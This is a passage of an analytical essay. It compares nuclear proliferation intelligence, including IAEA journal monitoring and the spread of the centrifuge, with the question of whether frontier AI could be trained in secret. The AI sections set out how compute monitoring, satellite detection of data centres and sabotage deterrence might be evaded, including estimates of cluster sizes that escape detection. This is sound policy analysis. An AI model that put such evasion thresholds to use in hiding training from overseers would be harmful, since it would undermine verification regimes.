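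One of Montgomery's examples was the American claim that North Korea had a programme to enrich uranium with centrifuges, which Montgomery doubted in 2010. That November, North Korea showed visiting American experts a centrifuge plant. Later evidence can show that an apparent overestimate was correct, and the reverse can happen too.

Bollfrass found almost the opposite pattern in American, British and German archives. British and American estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European ones were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Bollfrass thinks people remember spectacular failures and seldom hear about correct estimates.

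These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies counted different things. Montgomery and Mount counted countries, rating how well the United States had judged each one's progress. They looked only at countries thought to have tried for a bomb, so they gave no credit for correctly concluding that a country had not tried. Miller counted separate statements about intentions, and Bollfrass counted whole estimates. An agency could judge a country's intentions correctly for ten years and still be badly wrong about when that country would complete a bomb.

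Judgement also affects whether a forecast counts as correct, as the Indian case shows. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India's test came five years and four months later, so *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* calls the prediction literally correct. Later in 1969 the committee promised ministers six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one, but added that India could prepare only a demonstration quickly and in secret. Neither Britain nor the United States gave any warning of India's 1974 test.

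The same study found that agencies clearly overestimated in a minority of cases, mostly when they expected an arms race. More information about intentions did not reliably improve estimates. American assessments of Argentina did not mention a secret enrichment plant there, though the CIA later said it had known of the plant since 1981. A former Argentine official recalled misleading an American embassy attaché with a staged visit in which "everything was camouflaged".

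Policymakers do not always act on a correct estimate. *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018) reports on eight case histories that former officials helped to check, and concludes that a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason for inaction. American analysts understood Pakistan's progress well, but policymakers had other priorities. When evidence of a South Korean programme emerged in the 1970s, the White House acted almost at once, partly because Congress had recently embarrassed the State Department over India.

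### Iraq in 2002

The most damaging false alarm came in October 2002, when American intelligence agencies judged in a national intelligence estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, American search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

The government had published a shortened version of the estimate, which the Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared with the classified one. The classified text said "We assess that" Iraq had resumed making several chemical agents, while the public text stated this as fact. The public version also dropped the dissents of the Energy Department, the Air Force and the State Department's intelligence bureau. The bureau had disagreed at length about the nuclear programme and aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy.

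This editing misled the public, but the main judgements in the classified version were wrong too. Montgomery's explanation, that estimates follow policy, accounts for only part of the error. Pollack, who was serving on President Clinton's National Security Council at the time, recalls in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that the agencies convinced the Clinton administration that Iraq had revived its programmes after inspectors left in 1998. The agencies therefore held this belief before the Bush administration planned for war.

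The agencies had missed Iraq's enrichment programme before 1991, and analysts did not want to be fooled again. Iraq also seems to have kept its intentions deliberately unclear to deter Iran. An analyst who remembered 1991 could understandably interpret a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment.

Fear of underestimating a threat also encourages analysts to exaggerate. According to *Watching the Bear*, a CIA study of its work on the Soviet Union, analysts sometimes leaned towards the most plausible worst case. An underestimate could bring disaster, but they believed an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". ORE's abolition in 1950, after it had missed both the Soviet bomb and the outbreak of the Korean War, supported that view. But Iraq showed that an overestimate can also help to start a war.

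Overconfidence makes all these errors worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that statements they rated 90 per cent likely were true only 58 per cent of the time. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, covering up to 25 years, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation but not changes in national borders.

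### What it means to find nothing

Analysts often have to decide how much to conclude from a search that found no sign of a programme. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that a country has one, and that their search had a 60 per cent chance of finding it if it existed and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such countries, 100 would have a programme. The search would find 60 of them and miss 40. It would also find nothing in the other 900 countries. Of the 940 countries where it found nothing, 40 would have a programme, which is about 4 per cent.

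If the search had only a 20 per cent chance of success, it would miss 80 of the 100 programmes. The probability that a programme exists after the search finds nothing would be 80 out of 980, or about 8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent beforehand, so a weak search should hardly change the estimate. In general, if p is the probability beforehand and d is the chance of detection, the probability after finding nothing is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

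The same formula helps explain the misjudgment about Iraq. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and by March 2003 had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. If an analyst had been 90 per cent sure that a programme existed and had given the inspectors a 60 per cent chance of finding it, the analyst should still have been 78 per cent sure afterwards. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the figure would have been 88 per cent. The analyst would have had to start out less sure, or give the inspectors a better chance of finding a programme, to conclude correctly that there was none.

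The chance of detection is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because agencies cannot count the programmes they missed. It also depends on the method the builders chose, as agencies learned from Iraq's use of magnets to enrich uranium.

Repeating a search that found nothing may not help. Two independent searches, each with a 60 per cent chance of detecting a secret programme, would lower a 10 per cent probability that one exists to under 2 per cent if both found nothing. If both rest on the same mistaken assumption, such as ORE's uranium figures, the second adds almost no information.

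### Reading journals for safeguards

Iraq's success in hiding its programme led the IAEA to look for undeclared work as well as to check declared material. Countries that accept the Additional Protocol, a model agreement the agency adopted in 1997, must also describe research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel), even when it involves no nuclear material. The agency can compare these descriptions with what each country's scientists publish.

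Analysts at the International Atomic Energy Agency work from a technical outline of the nuclear fuel cycle that lists the equipment, materials and research associated with each step. They search journals, conference papers and reports for matching work, note the authors and institutes, and check whether the country has declared the activity. If it hasn't, the agency may ask questions or request a visit. Most of these mismatches have innocent explanations, such as that the study was theoretical or the experiment was done abroad.

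Papers by current and former staff of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to suspect that Egypt had conducted unreported experiments with nuclear material. Egypt acknowledged failures to report, which the IAEA described in 2005. The experiments were small, and the IAEA did not conclude that they were part of a weapons programme. Checking published papers worked here because the scientists had published openly, apparently without meaning to hide anything.

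Bollfrass found that intelligence agencies' estimates tended to be more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter, and that the commitments a government refused to make were useful clues to the options it wanted to keep. Estimates were less accurate for large programmes and for those that relied heavily on imports.

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, lets analysts cover far more papers than they could read. They can count who publishes on a subject, map who works with whom and look for changes over time. So far this has been most useful for describing a country's known expertise, which again mainly helps in judging whether it could build a weapon. Analysts did not discover the Iraqi, Soviet or Syrian programmes this way.

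A computer can also look for the kind of silence that Flyorov noticed, but it would pick up many innocent gaps. Suppose that 5 per cent of 1,000 research groups stop publishing in an ordinary year, and that one more stops because it has moved into secret work. An analyst would have to rule out about 50 innocent groups to find it.

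## Whether advanced AI could be built in secret from published research

An analyst could learn little about AI from a gap in published research, because the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. In October 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks it has useful knowledge that is not in published research.

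The standard for advanced AI also rises quickly. Anyone can now download a better model than the best of 2024, so a group that secretly trained a model of that quality would gain very little. The claim that advanced AI could be built in secret matters only if a group could match or nearly match the best models of its own day.

### Ideas developed on a few chips

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much hardware researchers need to develop new ideas in AI. Barnett listed 36 innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, whose developers had described their training in detail. All 36 concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the compute behind its experiments, meaning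 both the calculations and the hardware that performed them.

Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations on eight or fewer H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and analysts often measure other hardware in H100-equivalents. About half could also have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, ran their experiments on one machine with eight older and much slower chips.

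A quarter of the innovations took hardly any computation to develop. They were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a method of spreading training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

These findings support the first premise. All 36 ideas are in the open literature, so a newcomer can read about them. A company, a university department or even a well-funded clandestine group could afford enough hardware to look for more such ideas. Barnett concluded that American export controls on chips were unlikely to slow the progress of such ideas in rival states.

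But Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported in the paper introducing each idea. The estimates leave out failed attempts, the earlier work that an idea built on and many later tests on larger models. They also leave out whatever companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret. The innovations therefore took more computing power than the estimates suggest, although Barnett points out that researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to economise.

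The requirements are also growing. Excluding ideas that needed hardly any calculation, the number of calculations required rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The amount of hardware required grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year, much faster than chip prices fell. If these trends continue, a typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

Small experiments can also be misleading. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that many ideas work well in small models but poorly in large ones, and that the benefit of some of the most important innovations depends on scale. A group with eight chips might find ten promising ideas and have no way to tell which would work in large models. The French had a similar problem in 1967 with their three hydrogen bomb designs, but they had a place to test them.

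### Matching OpenAI's first reasoning model

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and that o1 did better with more time to think. The company kept the details of the training secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Rivals knew that such a model was possible and roughly how to approach it, but not the mechanism or the exact settings.

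Several laboratories had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1 preview. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after the preview, and published how it had trained the model. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many, a figure it calls speculative. The academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 had needed seven months.

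OpenAI's secrecy delayed DeepSeek by at most four months after the preview. The delay may have been shorter, since DeepSeek may already have been working on the problem. Either way, it was far shorter than the gaps of years between countries' first hydrogen bombs. A laboratory with enough chips can test an AI idea without building a reactor or finding a site for a test explosion.

R1 shows what a well-equipped company can do, because DeepSeek already had thousands of chips and an experienced staff. It is not evidence of what a small clandestine group could do. DeepSeek may also have relied on more than published research, since American officials say it learned from American models.

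### A tenfold gap in compute

Compute is AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, because even a group with the right ideas cannot train a leading model without it. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether companies this far behind could make up the difference, and reasoned that a better method narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one.

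Poorer companies could try to invent better methods. A shortage of chips gives them a reason to try risky ways of saving compute, and DeepSeek has found several that work. But richer companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Some of the best methods also save more compute in larger training runs, which benefits the companies that already have the most compute.

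Copying the leaders is less of an advantage than it seems, because the leaders can copy their followers too. Copying also takes time. A company that understood a rival's new method on the day it was released would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Poorer companies that copy also still have to find out what works. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

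This spending is Epoch AI's strongest evidence, and it counts against the second premise. MiniMax and Zhipu AI employ capable people who can read everything their rivals publish, but they still have to do a lot of experimental work themselves. Epoch AI concludes that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot compete at the frontier, but it does not rule out the possibility and describes its evidence as limited.

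The argument is weaker for a group willing to be somewhat behind. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could reach the leader's present level in a little over two years without buying more chips, if it kept up with the improved methods.

### Open-weight models

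The best followers are far less than two years behind. Many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long these models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that a model can complete.

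The scores may overstate the followers' abilities, because developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests. The gap between the leaders' and followers' training runs may also be smaller than the gap in their total spending. Together, these could explain much of the difference between two years and a few months, and copying and distillation presumably explain the rest.

Open-weight models matter more to a clandestine group than its own ability to train one, because it can download an AI system a few months behind the best without working out the training methods or building a data centre. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent, because fissile material cannot be downloaded. But companies with large computing budgets trained these models and chose to release them, so their availability does not show that a small group could have built them or could overtake the leaders.

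### The American advisory on distillation

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory on Chinese AI companies' use of distillation, which means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. They named six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy.

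The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is good evidence of how much the companies wanted the material, but weaker evidence of how much it helped them. American physicists had the same difficulty judging how much Klaus Fuchs's information on the hydrogen bomb helped the Soviets.

DeepSeek had already denied the charge about R1. Its researchers told referees for *Nature*, which published the company's account of the model in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model was trained on web pages, some of which may have contained text written by other AI systems.

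The advisory's published list of models does not show that the original R1 depended on distillation. The agencies list a dozen American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and most of the listed models came out too late to have contributed to it, including GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions of R1 and V3. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, and the agencies may have secret evidence about how DeepSeek used them.

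The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it left out the true cost of distilled data. The figure was certainly incomplete, since DeepSeek said in its V3 report that it covered only the final training and excluded earlier research and experiments.

Journalists have used open sources to try to judge how much distillation has helped Chinese AI developers. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), and found that Chinese developers were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways. An American official told them that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers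 called it one factor among several. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the American disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector overall.

Epoch AI found that the compute saved by distilling smaller models from R1 depended heavily on the test, from several-fold on science questions to a hundredfold or more on mathematics. Scores also varied with model size. On a mathematics competition, R1 itself scored 79.8 per cent, the largest distilled model 72.6 per cent and the smallest 28.9 per cent. Across a broad range of tasks, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a company needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If that is right, distillation is a large advantage but does not by itself explain a rival's progress.

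Distillation also does not support the claim that published research is enough, because it depends on a rival's finished model. A company that queries an American model millions of times leaves records with the model's owner, so distillation could itself be detected. A group could distill an open-weight model instead, but that model would already be behind the leading ones.

### Which data centres outsiders can find

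A group that wants to train a leading model in secret has to hide its chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that data centres become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts of power. Larger sites are mostly detectable, chiefly from satellite pictures, if their owners make no effort to hide them.

The most useful visible sign is the cooling system. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and a 10-megawatt site usually gets rid of that heat through cooling towers or other large water-cooled equipment. Such a site can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the equipment stands out. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of cooling that hospitals and supermarkets have, and one with 100 chips has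 nothing distinctive on the outside.

Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for analysts to examine one by one. But millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a site with 100 chips.

The threshold rests on limited evidence. It comes from a program that classifies satellite pictures. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities not reflected in public research. The program's success with known data centres also does not show how many ordinary buildings it would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country.

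Analysts can also use sales records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which would put a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But analysts may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had located the buildings housing 15 per cent of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

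Sites are harder to detect when their owners are trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A state is the most likely owner of such a site, since it controls its own land and power supply.

Outsiders also cannot tell what a data centre is for just by finding it. American analysts saw Iraq's plant at Tarmiya but misread its purpose. Purpose is even harder to judge in AI because the same chips can serve customers one month and train a new model the next. A company with a large, well-known data centre might therefore keep a project secret without hiding any buildings.

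### How long the training would take

How much the 10,000-chip threshold matters depends on how long a site of that size would need to train a leading model. An H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second. Suppose a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Ten thousand chips then perform 4 × 10^18 calculations a second, so they need 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to perform 10^26 calculations. The table below applies the same assumptions to other sizes.

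| Calculations in the final training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^24 (Epoch AI's estimate for R1) | 116 days | 12 days | 1 day |
| 10^25 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 7.9 years | 290 days | 29 days |

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 calculations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, made a similar statement and added that some models had used considerably less, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A site near the limit of what satellites reliably find could therefore have done the final training of a model under 10^26 calculations in less than ten months.

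backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" left room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. If they took three times as much, 10,000 chips would need almost two and a half years. But Nesov also guessed that methods developed in 2026 save about a factor of three, which would bring the requirement back to 10^26.

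The project would also need compute for experiments, in addition to the final run. If they took twice as much compute as the run itself, the project would occupy the same 10,000 chips for about two and a half years instead of 290 days. Leading companies use far more. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, running 10,000 chips for 290 days would cost about $140 million, less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's spending that quarter. The comparison overstates what a secret project would need, because Anthropic also serves customers and a follower can skip experiments whose results are public. Even so, the compute used in one training run is a poor guide to the total compute behind a leading model.

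Better methods will make a project easier to hide. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, a model that takes 10^26 calculations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could perform that many in less than 11 months. But the hidden group would have to know the new methods, and the companies that develop them are publishing less. This secrecy could slow the group, although it has not kept well-equipped rivals far behind. The group would also only match today's best models, and the leading developers would have built better ones by the time it finished.

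Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended regulating large developers' models starting at 10^25 training calculations. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 could miss some capable models. Even at the lower threshold, 1,000 chips could do the training within a year, so a government could not rely on satellites to catch a developer that failed to report it.

### Looking for people

Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem in detecting hidden AI research. Chips and data centres are the only conspicuous physical inputs to AI research, and it needs relatively few of them. Scher therefore expects people to be the best source of information. Scher lists 28 measures to support possible limits on AI research, and eight of them concern covert projects. Whistleblowers have the highest priority, then intelligence on organisations already considered high-risk, then searches for unknown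 ones. The other five are interviews, international search warrants, public instructions from national leaders to obey the rules, lie detectors and sting operations.

This order fits the history of secret weapons programmes, in which defectors and photographs from inside revealed what satellites could not. Some of the measures also have working precedents. An American financial regulator, for example, offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But no member of the treaty banning chemical weapons has ever used its right to demand an inspection of any site at short notice, and scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening staff.

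Few people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which makes secret projects easier to detect. Scher suggests that there are tens of thousands of them, few enough for agencies to watch for unexplained moves. Analysts could also monitor AI papers, as the IAEA monitors nuclear ones, although this would mainly catch people who were not trying to hide.

Automation could remove much of this advantage. AI systems already do part of the research at leading companies, and Scher expects their share to grow. A project that relies on them needs fewer people who might defect or talk. It might also avoid the internal secrecy that slowed the Soviet biological programme. If AI systems can eventually do the research unaided, a secret project will need compute but hardly any experts.

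### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists hope to deter a secret or reckless project by threatening to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rival states would disable any AI project that seemed likely to give one of them lasting dominance. They were mainly concerned with superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

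The threat works only if each state can tell how far the other has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that states can do this. Chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because a new algorithm may matter as much. A breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it and governments to respond. The work may be spread over many laboratories. And spying can raise tensions, since an agent who can monitor a project can also steal from it.

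Anthropic's figures support the first of these objections. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet did almost equally well on the standard measure of pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability because the company had improved them through reinforcement learning. Someone tracking only pretraining would have missed this difference in ability.

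AI Frontiers also cites DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. But DeepSeek had already released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and a technical report on V3 in December. The episode is better evidence that officials misjudged public information than that a company can keep such a project secret.

False alarms are at least as serious a problem. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and conclude that it is close to superintelligence. Such mistakes are likely if secret projects are rare. Suppose that one of 1,300 large data centres is secretly training a dangerous model, and that analysts would wrongly suspect 1 per cent of the others. They would then suspect about 13 innocent sites, even if they also found the guilty one.

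Photographs taken inside the building at al-Kibar showed that it contained a reactor before Israel bombed it, but a photograph of a hall full of chips would not show what they were computing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that states must learn to tell threatening projects from ordinary services, and hope that AI-assisted verification will eventually help. AI Frontiers replies that the tools do not yet exist and may arrive only after the critical advances.

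## What secrecy can and cannot do against proliferation

Telling a threatening project from an ordinary one was already a problem in 1946. That year, a committee led by Dean Acheson, the American Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants for a plan to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its leading physicist. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, relied on controlling materials and plants, and hardly at all on secrecy.

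### A plan that gave secrets away

The consultants wanted an international Atomic Development Authority, rather than nations, to carry out the "intrinsically dangerous" activities, chiefly mining uranium, producing fissile material and making weapons. Governments and private bodies would keep as much freedom as possible to do other research. The consultants rejected the simpler idea of letting nations run the plants under inspection because they thought inspectors alone could never police rivals. Under their plan, inspectors would not have to judge anyone's intentions, because a uranium mine or an enrichment plant in national hands would break the rules whatever its stated purpose.

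The plan required the United States to disclose information that other countries did not have. Oppenheimer and the other consultants considered this knowledge part of the American monopoly and accepted that sharing any of it could speed up a rival. They were willing to give up a temporary lead for a system of control that might last.

The proposal was never tested. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In August Truman signed the law that created Restricted Data, and the United States relied on secrecy instead.

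### Prevention, delay, cost and doubt

Even if all three premises of the argument that secrecy is futile are true, the conclusion does not follow. As the consultants' view suggests, secrecy may still delay builders, raise their costs or leave them unsure whether the technology will work.

Delaying a programme can sometimes prevent it from finishing, because governments change their minds. Suppose that a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance each year of ending early, perhaps because a new leader cancels it or an ally finds out and objects. If the work takes five years, 59 per cent of such programmes will finish. If keeping research secret stretches the work to eight years, only 43 per cent will. For a more determined builder, with a 2 per cent chance of stopping each year, the same delay lowers the figure only from 90 to 85 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a delay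 of a few years can matter much more against a hesitant government than against a committed one.

Higher costs matter most to builders with little money. Doubt about whether a design will work as intended is a greater obstacle for builders who cannot test it. The Livermore physicists finished a bomb design without knowing how large the explosion would be. A state could find out by testing a bomb, but a clandestine group with enough material for only one could not, and it might decide that the attempt was not worth the risk.

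### Gernot Zippe's centrifuge

The gas centrifuge is the best test of what secrecy can achieve, because many countries have built one and the United States tried hard to keep it from spreading. The machine enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. The Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges, partly because they kept breaking down. After the war, Austrian and German scientists held in the Soviet Union helped develop a simple centrifuge that worked, and Soviet engineers had perfected it by 1953.

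The Soviet government let the prisoners go home in 1956. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes what followed in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). Within about a year, the basic centrifuge design had reached three countries by word of mouth. American intelligence officers questioned one of the former prisoners, West Germany hired two, and Dutch designers met one at a conference. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission paid one of the former prisoners, the Austrian Gernot Zippe, to come to the United States and rebuild the centrifuge.

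The commission then publicly released Zippe's reports, although it treated its own centrifuge research as secret. According to Kemp, officials doubted that the Soviet design had much potential and found it inconvenient to classify a foreigner's work. They did not know that the Soviet Union had opened a centrifuge plant in 1957. American intelligence regularly judged that the Soviets had no centrifuges, and learned of the plants only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

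Soviet secrecy therefore kept the Americans doubtful about how well the machine worked for more than thirty years. But it probably also led them to publish a description of it sooner than they would have if they had known.

### Classification from 1960

The commission soon changed its mind. In February 1960 its contractor Union Carbide estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years to produce bomb-grade uranium with centrifuges. A country such as Brazil would need six and a half years, and one such as Egypt would need eight years and outside help. These figures come from declassified papers cited in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015). John McCone, the commission's chairman, joked to a congressional committee that the technology might be within the reach of "a group of Chicago gangsters".

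McCone and the Secretary of State, Christian Herter, asked the British, Dutch and West German governments to classify their work, and all three agreed in 1960 and 1961. Officials knew they were starting late. One State Department adviser told Congress that they were trying to classify "any further developments". British experts warned that someone might be able to make bomb-grade uranium using what was already in print, though not economically. The American negotiators accepted that this was possible, but passed on the leading Dutch designer's view that the unpublished know-how might be the key. McCone thought controlling the secret might prove almost impossible but was "worth trying".

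### Twenty countries

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp argued that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. He based this on the history of twenty countries that had succeeded. Seventeen started with small, simple machines that export controls do not effectively cover, and fourteen needed no foreign help to reach a level suitable for making weapons.

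The early American and British centrifuge programmes of 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff each, and their engineers began with almost no relevant knowledge, but they had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia's team started with three people, never grew beyond six and took almost six years, the longest of any independent programme. The average across all programmes with known dates was 25 months, give or take 11. Kemp estimated from a German company's 1959 price that the centrifuges for a small weapons programme might cost less than $10 million in 2012 money, not counting the building, pipes and controls.

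These times cover only the development of a machine. A country would still have to build a plant, run it and make a bomb, so Kemp's average does not contradict Union Carbide's longer estimates. The record includes only successes, as with the hydrogen bomb.

The study is strong evidence that classification after 1960 did not stop basic centrifuges from spreading. It is weaker evidence that secrecy could never have stopped them, because Zippe's reports were public by then. Programmes followed in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil, and almost all of them based their research on the reports. Nobody knows how many would have succeeded, or how soon, if the commission had kept the reports secret. The design was already spreading by word of mouth, but much more slowly.

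Kemp's argument about the present does not depend on that question. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes him as saying that "the technologies needed to make nuclear weapons have remained static" while the abilities of states have grown. Machine tools, computers and later publications have made the work easier than it was for the Australians, and governments cannot withdraw material that libraries have held for decades.

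### Whether foreign help mattered

Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013), in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, put far more weight on foreign help. They found that of roughly two dozen countries that had pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years, almost all relied on foreign supplies in important ways, and almost all benefited from another country's classified information. If they are right, classification does protect information that weapons builders want.

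Iraq is their best example. It began its centrifuge programme in 1987 with an old, inefficient American design that had never been secret. By early 1988, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, Iraqi engineers were having many problems making parts and running test machines. German engineers then helped them. Kemp agrees that this help was sound and brought Iraq closer to a useful centrifuge, and that South Africa gained in the same way.

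Pakistan supports Kemp's argument better. In 1975 A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch contractor, stole an advanced centrifuge design that the Dutch had classified. The drawings lacked key manufacturing details, and the machine was very hard to make. Pakistan's engineers had to make so many compromises that their version performed worse than those independent programmes usually built. Kemp thinks the theft probably slowed Pakistan down. He cannot prove this, since nobody can rerun the programme without Khan, but it fits the experience of other builders who received a design without the skill behind it.

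The two sides are partly answering different questions. Albright and colleagues counted countries that wanted weapons, whereas Kemp's twenty include several, such as Australia and Italy, that never built any. Kemp also asked what countries needed, rather than what they had used, as Albright and colleagues did. A government that buys a part it could have made itself does so to save time, money or trouble. If others refuse to sell, it may still succeed, but later and at greater expense.

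Foreign purchases also make a programme easier to discover. American intelligence missed Libya's centrifuge programme for about 16 years, and much of what it eventually learned was about Libya's dealings with Khan, whom it was already watching. Kemp concludes from this that if governments shut down the black market, future builders may rely on their own engineers and become harder to find.

Kemp would keep export controls because they still limit access to better centrifuges and to other routes to the bomb. He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the remaining barrier is knowing how to organise and run a research programme. Libya, and possibly Iraq, fell short in this, and obstacles to getting technology made their weaknesses worse. Controls may therefore be most effective against the states least able to manage such work. Kemp would put more effort into the reasons governments want weapons.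 Most countries that could make bomb-grade uranium have chosen not to build a bomb, and neither secrecy nor a lack of equipment explains that choice.

### What secrecy costs

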